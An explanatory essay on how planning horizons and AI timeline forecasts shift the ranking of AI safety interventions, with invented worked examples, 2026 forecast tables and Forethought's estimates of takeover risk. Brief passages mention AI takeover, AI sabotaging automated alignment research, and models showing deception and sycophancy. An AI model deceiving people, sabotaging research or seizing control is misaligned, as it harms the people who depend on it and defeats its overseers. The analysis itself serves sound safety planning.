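# How the planning horizon changes which AI safety interventions look worthwhile

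## What a planning horizon is and how it changes a ranking

AI safety is the work of preventing harm from artificial intelligence, such as fraud committed with today's chatbots or damage done by a future system that people can no longer control. Governments, companies and charities that fund this work have to choose between projects that take very different amounts of time to produce results. A planning horizon is the latest date at which results count in a plan. Everyone who compares projects has one, even if they never chose it, and changing it can move a project from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

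The projects fall into roughly four kinds. Near-term harm mitigation deals with the fraud, discrimination, unsafe products and cyber incidents that come with AI systems already in use. Technical safety research looks for ways to make AI systems behave as their makers intend and to check that they do. Field-building means recruiting, training and organising people so that more of them do safety work later. Policy work aims at laws, standards and international agreements.

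AI safety interventions differ a good deal in payoff lag, the time between paying for an intervention and its first useful result. A filter for scam messages can help within months. A student who joins a training programme this year may need five years or more before she does research that matters. Policy work has no typical lag, since an agency can issue guidance in weeks and a treaty can take a decade. Interventions also differ in how long their results last. A filter that catches the output of this year's models may miss next year's, while a trained researcher can stay useful for a whole career. Because the interventions that take longest to produce results are often the ones whose results last longest, the choice of end date has a large effect on the ranking.

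### Where the end date comes from

Some people take their end date from a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI means AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. They want their work to pay off before then, because afterwards it may come too late or no longer fit the world. A forecast of when transformative AI or some other milestone will arrive is called an AI timeline, and it is best expressed as a probability distribution over many years. Someone who picks a single year from that distribution and drops every project that would finish later is treating the forecast as a deadline.

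A cost-benefit analysis adds up costs and benefits over a span of years called the appraisal period. The official who writes the analysis usually takes the end date of this period from a rulebook or from the office's previous analysis. Within the period, the official also applies a discount rate, the percentage by which a result counts for less if it comes a year later. Governments often fix this rate by rule too.

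Calendars also set planning horizons. A grant runs for two years, a budget runs for one, and a minister serves until the next election. Levin, writing in Multiplier in 2026, sorts his forecasts into four-year blocks because policy careers in the United States tend to follow presidential administrations.

"Five years" in a plan can refer to a forecast deadline, an appraisal period or the length of a grant. Someone with a forecast deadline believes that later results will be worth little. An analyst with a fixed appraisal period may believe that later results are worth as much as ever, but she doesn't count them. A programme manager whose grant has ended may believe the same, but she needed something to show before the renewal. So a funder's preference for quick projects isn't enough to tell whether the funder expects transformative AI soon. New evidence about AI should change a forecast deadline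 but not the end of the fiscal year.

### Three projects and three horizons

Suppose a funder can put a million dollars into one of three projects. The example and its numbers are invented, and the units stand for whatever measure of good the funder prefers. A safeguard, such as a fraud filter, yields 10 units a year in years 1 to 4. A research project yields 12 a year in years 3 to 8. A student programme yields nothing until year 7, then 20 a year.

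| Project | Total by year 3 | Total by year 8 | Total by year 15 | Weighted by probability | Weighted by probability and leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | 30 | 40 | 40 | 36 | about 55 |
| Research | 12 | 72 | 72 | 48 | 48 |
| Student programme | 0 | 40 | 180 | 52 | 28 |

The projects are the same in every column, and only the horizon changes. With a three-year horizon, the safeguard ranks first by a wide margin and the student programme has no value. With an eight-year horizon, research ranks first. With a fifteen-year horizon, the student programme is worth more than the other two combined.

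If we add up the yields year by year, the safeguard leads at every horizon up to five years, research leads from six to nine, and the student programme leads from ten onward. A funder should therefore change her choice if she moves her horizon from five years to six, but not if she moves it from ten years to fifty.

Now suppose the funder is unsure of the horizon and puts 40% on three years, 40% on eight and 20% on fifteen. If she plans for her median of eight years, she funds research. But the student programme has the highest expected value, which is the average of the three cases weighted by their probability. It comes to 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 40 + 0.2 × 180 = 52, against 48 for research and 36 for the safeguard. Most of that 52 comes from the fifteen-year case, even though she gives it only a 20% chance. Planning for the median leaves out unlikely but valuable cases like this, which is one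 reason the philosopher Toby Ord urges people to plan over a broad spread of dates.

The last column adds leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be true. Leverage might be higher when time is short, perhaps because fewer people will have started working on the problem by then. The column uses multipliers of 3, 1 and 1/3 for the short, middle and long cases. Levin adopts these multipliers in Multiplier but acknowledges that they may be totally wrong. For the safeguard, the sum is now 0.4 × 3 × 30 + 0.4 × 1 × 40 + 0.2 × 1/3 × 40, or about 55. The safeguard now ranks first, and the student programme drops from first to last.

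A factor much smaller than three is enough to change the order. If the short-case multiplier is L and the long-case multiplier is 1/L, the student programme ranks first only while L is below about 1.2. Research ranks first from there to about 2.2, and the safeguard ranks first above that. Nobody can estimate leverage nearly that precisely, so a funder with these three options and these probabilities would not know which is best, and her answer would depend mostly on her guess for L.

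The example is crude in two ways. First, it gives no credit for results after the horizon, but Levin argues that many of the most important decisions about AI will fall in the years before and after a technical milestone. He reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, places about 40% of the importance after 2036, although Greenblatt also forecasts even odds of full automation of AI research by March 2031. Second, the example has a single winner. A funder with fifty million dollars would run short of good students or useful filters, so she would divide the money among several interventions, and the horizon would change how much each one gets.

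Levin gets the same kind of reversal from a career decision. Someone is choosing between starting a policy job in January 2027 and first taking a two-year master's degree that would make each later year of work 40% more useful. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the two paths tie, because seven years at the ordinary rate equals five years at 1.4 times that rate. When Levin spreads the arrival date over a distribution, the degree comes out slightly ahead. Its lead grows when he weights the years by how important their decisions are likely to be, but it falls behind once he adds leverage. Levin's numbers are also illustrative, so they aren't evidence that policy students should skip the degree. They do show that a two-year delay is enough to produce the effect, without a payoff fifteen years away.

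### Reading a forecast as a discount rate

A forecast can also shrink the value of later results a little more each year, much as a discount rate does, instead of acting as a cut-off. If the chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year is a constant h, the chance that it has not arrived after n years is (1 − h)ⁿ. If there is a 50% chance of arrival within five years, then (1 − h)⁵ = 0.5, and h is about 13% a year. Work that matures in eight years then has about a 33% chance (0.87⁸) of being ready in time, and work that matures in fifteen years has a 12.5% chance.

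That rate is much higher than the official rates for public projects, but it still reduces later yields far less sharply than a deadline does. Suppose two funders both have a median of five years. The first treats the median as a deadline and adds up the invented yields through year 5. She gets 40 for the safeguard, 36 for research and 0 for the student programme. The second uses the 13% rate to weight each year's yield by the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by the end of that year, and stops at year 15. He gets about 29, 35 and 42 for the same projects. Although they share the same median, the funders rank the projects in opposite orders.

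Real forecasts seldom have a constant yearly chance. Greenblatt's gives a 25% chance of full automation of AI research by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031. Counting from March 2026, that is about 11% a year at first and 15% a year later. In Ord's forecast, the yearly chance falls over time. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and he leaves a 10% chance that it takes more than a century, which implies between 5 and 6% a year until 2038 and under 2% a year after that. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2038, Ord's forecast implies that it is probably still decades away. A student programme benefits from that long tail, which can't be seen from the median alone.

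The comparison with discounting is misleading in one respect. A discount rate makes next year's result worth slightly less for certain, whereas the chance of transformative AI leaves it worth either its full value or, on the strict view, nothing. The average value is the same, but the funder can learn something by waiting only in the second case. If five years pass without transformative AI, she can review the evidence and make a new plan, so work that is easy to redirect has an advantage that a single discount rate leaves out.

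### Forecasts in late 2026

Timelines shortened sharply in November 2026, in large part because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems independently of the companies that build them. Its staff spent about three months inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was contributing to the research. Outsiders have limited ability to check this estimate because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative.

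Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published a new forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo. Their main milestone is the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AIs alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of reaching it before 2029. All of them now expect it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development down. Their different methods gave central dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. These dates agree fairly closely, but several of the methods rely on figures from Anthropic, so they are hardly independent of one another.

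Others moved in the same direction. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated by naive extrapolation that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, wrote that he now expects superintelligence by 2030, though earlier in the year he would have said it was at least "the better part of a decade" away. The head of the Alignment Research Center told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that without a slowdown there was a 1 in 3 chance, within a year, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thought the AI Futures Project had gone somewhat too far. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also disagreed with Kokotajlo in a conversation hosted by Patel (2026), in *AI researchers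 debate what we should do next*.

| Forecaster, with date in 2026 | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel, 13 November | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
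| Christiano, interviewed by Patel, 16 November | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown |
| Mowshowitz, 18 November | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, hosted by Patel, 27 November | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, hosted by Patel, 27 November | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029; median for full automation 2040 |
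| Greenblatt, as Levin gives it in Multiplier, early 2026 | Full automation of AI research | 25% by September 2028, 50% by March 2031 |
| Ord, early 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |

Some of the apparent disagreement arises because the milestones differ. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR studied only the automation of AI research. Whether automated AI research leads quickly to AI that beats experts in every field is a separate question. People with long timelines often expect a bottleneck at that step, such as the difficulty of collecting data in fields outside AI, and METR's findings give them no reason to expect otherwise.

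The milestone that matters for planning is the one after which the work stops being useful, and it varies with the work. Mowshowitz lists several candidates, including the first large effects on the physical world and the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. A fraud filter might stay useful well after AI has taken over AI research, while an attempt to get companies to agree on a slowdown probably has to succeed before then. The shortest forecasts in the table assume no slowdown, so if the attempt succeeds, the date it had to beat moves later.

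The gap between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's probabilities is large for slow projects, although they agreed that it was not huge. Kokotajlo's probability of over 50% before 2029 implies a yearly chance of at least 28%, and Erdil's 20% implies about 10%. If those yearly chances held steady, work that matures in eight years would have at most a 7% chance of arriving in time on Kokotajlo's view and about 43% on Erdil's. For work that matures in one year, the chances would be at most 72% and about 90%, a difference that would rarely change which project someone chooses.

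The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have changed as forecasts have shortened. Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, a short timeline meant roughly ten to twenty years, and a long one meant thirty years or more, with some doubt that transformative AI would arrive this century at all. By early 2026, short meant two to five years and long meant ten to twenty. In November Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, wrote that he was coming to think that transformative events may happen "within months rather than years". Erdil's date of 2040 now counts as a long timeline, though it would have sounded rash fifteen years ago. Advice to work on "long-timeline" projects can therefore mean quite different projects depending on when it was written, so it is safer to give a date.

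Forecasts can also change faster than the projects that depend on them can be completed. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Lifland's median for AI better than top experts at virtually everything was January 2035 at the start of the year, but by November he and his co-authors gave a 35 to 65% chance of reaching that milestone before 2028. A funder who used Lifland's median as her deadline in January would have had time for an eight-year research project. By the autumn, before the first year's work was finished, she would have had to give up most of the project.

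The recent record gives some reason to expect forecasts to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress, superforecasters most of all. Only the heads of AI companies had expected faster progress, and only slightly. But this covers a single period, in which progress was unusually fast. Readers also make forecasts look worse than they were by treating them as deadlines. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told a story in which superhuman AI arrives in that year, and many people took the title as a prediction. They later explained in a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. When a distribution has a long right-hand tail, the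 most likely year can easily come well before the median.

Mowshowitz argues that a plan should hold up whether the crucial events come earlier or later than expected. He writes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it stakes everything on 2027 and has no fallback if the events come later. In the invented example, this rules out putting all the money into either the student programme, which yields nothing before year 7, or the safeguard, which yields nothing after year 4.

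## Arguments about when safety work is worth most

A 2014 survey asked 174 experts by what year roughly human-level AI was as likely as not to exist, and their median answer was 2040. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, took this to mean that most of the danger from AI was 25 to 35 years away, and asked what kinds of work should come first. Existential risks are threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Ord identified five ways that timing affects the value of work on these risks, one of which is a reason to wait and four of which are reasons to start early.

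The reason to wait is that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to predict what form it will take. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may learn that another kind mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. This is a much stronger argument against early research on specific technical problems than against gathering money, advocates or political influence, which people can redirect once they know more.

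Course setting means finding out whether an effort is heading in the right direction and correcting it if not. A correction is worth more the earlier it comes, which favours doing research on priorities early. Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep, such as a degree or a better-run organisation. It favours early training, since someone who graduates at 25 has more years to use the degree than someone who graduates at 45.

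Growth means using work now to get more work later. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much labour in two or three decades. Movement-building, which means persuading others to join the effort, can grow by more than 10% a year until it has reached everyone who is easily interested. Ord thought that an hour of it could well produce a hundred extra hours later. If those hours have to come from compound growth at 20% a year, one hour becomes a hundred in about 25 years, but only six in ten years and fewer than two in three. So the case for movement-building in 2014 depended heavily on the horizon Ord had in mind.

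Serial depth is the number of steps that have to happen one after another. However many builders there are, they can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. Research that builds on earlier research also has to be done in order, which favours starting foundational theory early. Ord was least sure of this effect, because the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most.

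He concluded that the next decade should put more emphasis on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and that research on specific risks should get more attention in later decades. He guessed that specific research in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He allowed for some early research, to learn whether a risk was credible and to give a movement something to organize around. An early reply to his post put the second reason for early research more bluntly, saying that people who talk about doing research instead of doing it attract others who like to talk rather than others who like research.

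### How the advice held up

The nearsightedness argument has held up well. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, Ord pointed out that nine years earlier there were no large language models or transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. Research in 2014 on the details of some other design would mostly not have applied to them.

Field-building has had successes too. Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared AI might arrive too soon, but he now counts the book among the best things he has done. He chose these cases because they went well, so they are weak evidence about the average project of this kind.

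In January 2026 Toby Tremlett, who runs debates on the Effective Altruism Forum, drew readers' attention back to the 2014 paper and asked whether the past decade should have had more community growth at the expense of research. The few people who commented leaned towards yes, which is thin evidence. One of them thought that talent and resources had drained away from good sources of growth several times. Whether the advice was right overall depends on when transformative AI arrives, which nobody knows yet. Ord's decade ended in 2024, which leaves 14 years for direct research if transformative AI arrives in 2038, his current median, but only three if it arrives in 2027.

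Ord thinks the emphasis has since shifted too far towards early dates. In another forum thread, Tremlett's *Propose a debate topic* (2026), he wrote that planning for early AI had become "less of a hedge and more of a full-on bet". Dylan Richardson replied that typical forecasts in the community were reasonable and only some people and organisations had gone to extremes. Ord answered that even if the median date is right, too little work is aimed at the half of cases in which AI arrives later.

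### Planning for an early or a late arrival

People who are unsure when advanced AI will arrive still have to decide which dates to prepare for. *What timelines to act on* (Delaney, 2026) separates the probability of a timeline from its leverage, and collects arguments about leverage, each of which depends on a premise that could be false.

| Argument | Premise | Example of its effect |
|---|---|---|
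| **For planning on an early arrival** | | |
| Neglectedness: fewer people will have worked on the problem by then | Extra work helps less as the total grows | Moves research on current models up |
| Predictability: the near future will look more like the present | Useful work has to fit details that change | Moves policy work inside today's AI companies up |
| Concentration of risk: early arrival is the most dangerous case | Effort can still reduce that danger | Moves monitoring of new models up |
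| Ease of switching: people can turn to long-term plans later | Long-term work loses little by starting late | Moves student programmes down |
| **For planning on a late arrival** | | |
| Career growth: people gain influence as they get older | They stay in the field and keep rising | Moves graduate study up |
| Steps in sequence: some work needs many years in a row | Money can't replace the missing years | Moves international agreements up |
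| Political openings: a later government may listen more | The next government really is more receptive | Moves lobbying of the current US administration down |
| Playing to your outs: work on the cases where success is possible | Early arrival means near-certain failure | Moves foundational theory up |
| Flourishing: the best futures need long preparation | Most of the value lies in those futures | Moves research on society after transformative AI up |

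Delaney finds the case for early dates slightly stronger, though he admits it is hard to weigh the arguments against each other. He suggests planning around the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which one thinks arrival is 30% likely. That is roughly early 2029 on Greenblatt's forecast and 2033 on Ord's.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) is the source of the neglectedness argument. Ord added it to his paper as a reason to do more early research than he had advised. Cotton-Barratt reasons that when we have very little idea how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work. An extra researcher-year then adds an amount proportional to 1/x, where x is the total work done by the time AI arrives. Suppose x is 5,000 researcher-years if AI arrives early and 50,000 if it arrives late. An extra researcher-year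 is worth ten times as much in the early case, so preparing for early arrival is as valuable as preparing for late arrival even if early arrival is only a tenth as likely.

The same formula gives a different answer for field-building. If a student programme increases the total work ever done on a problem by 1%, it adds log(1.01) to the result whether that total is 5,000 or 50,000, so the early case loses its advantage. This version assumes that the field keeps growing exponentially and that its growth comes from the work already done, which Cotton-Barratt considers unrealistic. His rough estimates for the two versions pointed in opposite directions, and he expected the truth to be somewhere in between.

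The predictability argument is the nearsightedness argument again, but it now supports doing specific research soon, whereas with 25 years to go it made sense to leave that research until later. If only two or three years remain, the leading companies, the technology and the US president will probably be much the same as today. By 2035, Ord suggests, a crash might have removed some of today's leading AI companies, China might be ahead on chips, and AI might have pushed unemployment into double digits. Advice tailored to one company's safety team would then be worth little.

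In *AGI Timelines in Governance*, Simeon Campos (2022) proposed separate strategies for AGI arriving before and after 2030. For the early case, he favoured promoting a security mindset inside AI companies and thought it 70% likely that national policy would have no strong positive effects. Delaney is more hopeful about US policy, which he thinks matters on nearly all timelines. He expects Chinese domestic policy and middle-power policy to matter more if AI arrives later.

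People who think early arrival would be especially dangerous can still disagree about whether to focus on it. Delaney notes that if catastrophe is unlikely overall, much of the risk probably comes from unusually early arrival, so efforts to prevent catastrophe should focus there. If catastrophe is very likely overall, late arrival may be humanity's best chance, and safety work may achieve more in that case.

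Both conclusions can be right if the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first as preparation increases, then quickly, then slowly again. On the standard logistic curve, a little extra preparation raises the chance of success by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the current chance. Suppose an optimist puts p at 70% for early arrival and 97% for late arrival. Extra preparation for the early case is then about seven times as effective. For a pessimist who puts the figures at 2% and 30%, preparation for the late case is about eleven times as effective. The two could therefore agree about arrival dates and still fund different projects. According to *Success without dignity*, an essay on how the world might avoid an AI takeover, humanity isn't stuck at the bottom of the curve and every improvement helps.

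Even a pessimist doesn't have to bet that transformative AI will arrive late. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish borrows a term from the card game Magic, where an "out" is a card that would still let a losing player win. He warns against assuming that one particular unlikely scheme will work, and suggests that people may need to spend most of their time looking for outs. His examples include policies that would give humanity more time. A pessimist who expects transformative AI in 2028 could therefore work on policies to delay it, on a very short deadline.

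How much career growth matters depends on the person. Delaney would have people in key government jobs or at leading AI companies concentrate on very early dates and high-school students on later ones, even if they all share one forecast. The political argument is specific to the Trump administration. If it is unusually unlikely to act on AI safety, advocates might do better to prepare for its successor, but only if the crucial decisions come after January 2029. Delaney also sees a drawback to the flourishing argument, because autocracies, notably China, may be more likely to lead AI development if it takes longer, which would make those futures less valuable.

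### Whether long-term work can wait

Suppose a hundred researchers think that transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in four years or in fourteen. If they all prepare for the early date, they do 400 researcher-years of work before it. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by then, they have another ten years, or 1,000 researcher-years, to prepare for the later date. If they instead divided their time evenly for the first four years, the early case would get 200 researcher-years and the late case 1,200. The late case gets more work either way, which is an argument for leaving long-term projects until later.

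This count treats a year of work in year 5 as a perfect substitute for one in year 1. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes that, arguing that not all work for long timelines "can be costlessly deferred". For example, a movement that grows by 20% a year becomes about 13 times as large in fourteen years but only about six times as large in ten. If it started four years late, it would need about twice as many founding members to catch up. The loss is smaller if the movement runs out of willing recruits after, say, eight years of growth. Even with the late start, it then reaches the same size by year 12, and loses only the work that the extra members would have done before then.

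More founding members wouldn't speed up an agreement that has to pass through fixed stages. If negotiation, ratification and setting up inspections take eleven years, a four-year delay pushes completion to year 15, too late for a deadline in year 14, whatever the budget. Delaney writes only that some agreements may need such a sequence. The eleven-year figure may be too high, since governments can move quickly in a crisis.

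In Ord's example, a book takes about five years to have a real effect. He sees a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives before then, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time, because the best option is often several times better than the next best.

The loss is much larger on shorter forecasts. If we treat the forecasters' milestones as deadlines, a book begun in March 2026 keeps half its value on Greenblatt's forecast. Kokotajlo now gives better than even odds that his milestone will arrive before 2029, so a book begun today would keep less than half its value and would have to be more than twice as good as an alternative that is useful immediately. These figures leave out the value of partial results, though. *Enough about AI timelines* complains that people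 drop good projects that would peak in 2029 for worse ones that finish sooner, although the slower project may already have achieved something useful by the deadline.

Of all long-term work, engineering has the most to gain from a delay. *You should delay engineering heavy research* argues that researchers should put off large projects with no urgent deadline until AI can speed up the work. It draws an analogy with space travel, where a probe launched in 2040 with a better engine might reach Alpha Centauri before one launched in 2025.

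But unlike a probe, a research project can switch to faster tools partway through. Suppose a project needs four years at today's speed, and AI doubles that speed after one year. A team that starts now finishes in two and a half years. A team that waits for the better tools finishes in three, but has the first year free for other work. Waiting saves half a year of labour and delays the result by half a year, so it makes sense only if the team has something better to do first.

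### Leaving unfinished research to AI

Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, questions whether people need to finish long-term research on alignment, the part of technical safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. If AI systems take over much of this research, even a very incomplete research agenda could help people decide which problems to give them. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement.

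Nesov applies this mainly to agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means to have goals and make decisions. It might take people decades to turn that theory into anything practical. His argument makes agent foundations a higher priority even for someone who is sure that AI will arrive soon. The argument matters less for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, because interpretability more plausibly has short-term uses.

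In the comments, Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that the AI systems would have to pursue the agenda. If the heads of AI companies don't respect it, the work may go to waste, so researchers should spend more effort on credibility. John Wentworth replied that researchers outside the companies could use the public models themselves. Lucas Teixeira expected companies to keep much more of their computing power for their own research once AI could automate it. Thane Ruthenis added that companies might stop selling their best models to the public, and that when progress is fast, even a 90-day delay in access could mean using a far weaker model.

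Another commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, accepted that half-finished theory is probably better than nothing but guessed that short timelines cut its usefulness by a factor of ten. Theory takes time away from monitoring current systems and from policy work. The theory might also be wrong, and AI researchers could then entrench the mistake. Charbel-Raphaël also suspected motivated reasoning, since theorists look for reasons to carry on. That suspicion doesn't refute Nesov's argument, but the lost time matters because the argument shows only that unfinished theory has some value, and a funder needs to know whether it has more value than the alternatives.

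The plan also depends on people being able to trust the AIs that do the research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that the plan could fail even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage the work. They point out that much alignment research has no clear test of success and that human judgement of it is systematically flawed. When developers train an AI on human approval, the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes, so ten studies that agree could be little better evidence than one. In most sciences later results expose such errors, but in alignment people might discover them only after a company has released a dangerous system.

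This is a serious problem for Nesov because agent foundations has few clear tests of success. It is also a reason to do some of the theory now, since people will be better able to judge an AI's answer if they already understand the question. One commenter on Nesov's post concluded that a way to verify an approach is among the most important things to prepare before handing research over.

AI systems have already done well at alignment research that is easy to score. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI agents had found ways to reduce measurable failures in AI models, such as deception and sycophancy, and that their best method beat ideas from experienced researchers. The evidence that AI can do theoretical work is weaker. In a 2026 discussion, *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a theorist wrote that AI was good at finding known facts and writing code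 but "almost always useless" for anything novel. The theorist was still testing two newer models, so this judgement may be out of date.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is most optimistic about automating research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. He proposes using a great deal of this automated research to help automate conceptual research safely. Agent foundations would mostly have to wait for that second stage. A funder who expects only a few months between the two stages and the point of no return therefore has less reason to pay for unfinished theory than one who expects several years.

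## Estimates of influence under short, medium and long timelines

In *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* (2023), Ryan Kidd proposed a simple way to turn arguments like these into a decision. Newcomers would estimate how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, is to arrive in 2027, 2032 and 2042. For each date, they would write down what they would do if they were sure of it, and how much that plan would reduce the risk of catastrophe. They would then multiply each plan's risk reduction by the probability of its date and choose the plan with the highest result.

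The difficult step is guessing how much each plan would achieve, and Kidd left that to the reader. In early 2026, Forethought and Levin each published numbers relevant to this step. The numbers are guesses, but they are explicit enough that a reader can change one and see how that affects the advice.

### Three dates for automated AI research

Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill wrote Forethought's note in January 2026 as rough research for discussion. They compared three dates by which AI might do all AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They looked only at leverage, leaving aside the probability of each date.

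If transformative AI arrives in 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely build it, and progress will then be very fast because it will come mostly from better software. The US government will have made no major investment in safety research. The AI safety community will be fairly rich from its investments in AI companies but won't have time to spend most of the money. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, AI like today's will have had about a decade to spread through the economy, China will have a substantial chance of leading, and progress after automation will probably be slower. If it arrives in 2045, the United States and China will be about equally likely to lead, and the transition may last long enough for people to assign large numbers of roughly human-level AI workers to safety research.

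Some projects clearly suit one date better than another. Taylor and MacAskill think outreach to high-school and college students is worth much less if the date is 2027. The same goes for building up AI safety work in China and for backing candidates for state office, who need years to rise to more influential positions. Detailed plans that use only techniques available now are worth most if the date is 2027. So are investments in today's leading AI companies, since a later date leaves more time for a crash or for rivals to overtake them.

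To compare the dates more generally, Taylor and MacAskill separate two ways of doing good. People can make an AI takeover less likely, meaning an event in which AI systems seize control from humanity. They can also make the future better if no takeover happens, for example by stopping a small group from using AI to stage a coup. A footnote in the newsletter version, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, gives a formula for the total gain. In slightly simpler notation, it is

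gain = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

where P is the probability of avoiding a takeover and K is the value of the future without one, on a scale from 0 (as bad as a takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). The subscript 0 means without the effort and 1 means with it.

If the chance of avoiding a takeover is 70% and K is 0.21, raising the chance to 71% adds 0.01 × 0.21 = 0.0021. Raising K to 0.22 instead adds 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007, over three times as much, although raising K by 0.01 may be much harder than raising the chance by one percentage point. Preventing a takeover is therefore worth more at dates when the future would go well without one, and improving the future is worth more at dates when humanity is likely to avoid a takeover.

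### The value of a future without a takeover

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated K for the three dates. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in "near-best" futures and that four things have to go right to reach one. Each probability below is conditional on everything in the rows above it going well.

| What has to go right | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
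| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have influence | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| **Published product (K)** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.14** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.043** |

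Extreme concentration of power means fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources. Other catastrophes include engineered pandemics and wars between great powers. Values are good enough if, after careful reflection, they would lead people to want something close to the best future. The last row covers cases where people lock in their values too early, fall for harmful ideas or fail to reach deals with groups that want different things.

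Taylor gave some of her working for the top row. If the date is 2027, she gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to overpower every rival, and the United States an 85% chance. She thinks such a lead would end in extreme concentration of power about half the time if China held it and 22% of the time if the United States did. The total risk is therefore 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding that outcome. For 2045 she puts China's chance of gaining the advantage at 50% and the American coup risk at only 7%, so most of the danger comes from China.

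On the published products, a future without a takeover is worth 29% more if the date is 2035 than if it is 2027 by Taylor's estimates, and 54% more by MacAskill's. Someone who could lower the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case should therefore plan for 2027 only if she could lower it in the 2027 case by more than 1.29 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.54 on MacAskill's. To justify planning for 2045, she would need to lower the risk by 58% more than in 2035 on MacAskill's figures, and by 93% more on Taylor's. The 93% seems to rest on an arithmetic error, because Taylor's factors for 2045 multiply to about 0.157 rather than the published 0.14. Correcting this lowers the 93% to about 75%.

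MacAskill's products are between a fifth and a third of Taylor's, mainly because he thinks far fewer people have good enough values. This hardly affects the thresholds, since a factor that is equally low at every date cancels out. The thresholds depend on how the factors change between dates, and Taylor and MacAskill are very unsure about the changes that matter most. Most of 2035's lead over 2027 comes from the rows on values and reflection. Taylor calls her numbers for both rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill feels particularly unsure about the reflection row. If each had given the same answers for 2027 as for 2035 in those two rows, the lead would shrink to 4% for Taylor and 6% for MacAskill.

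The thresholds also depend on treating any future short of near-best as worthless. If such a future is instead worth, on average, 30% as much as a near-best one, the value without a takeover is 0.3 + 0.7K, and 2035's lead over 2027 falls to about 9% on Taylor's figures and 5% on MacAskill's. On these figures, someone who mainly wants humanity to survive in reasonable comfort has little reason to prefer either date.

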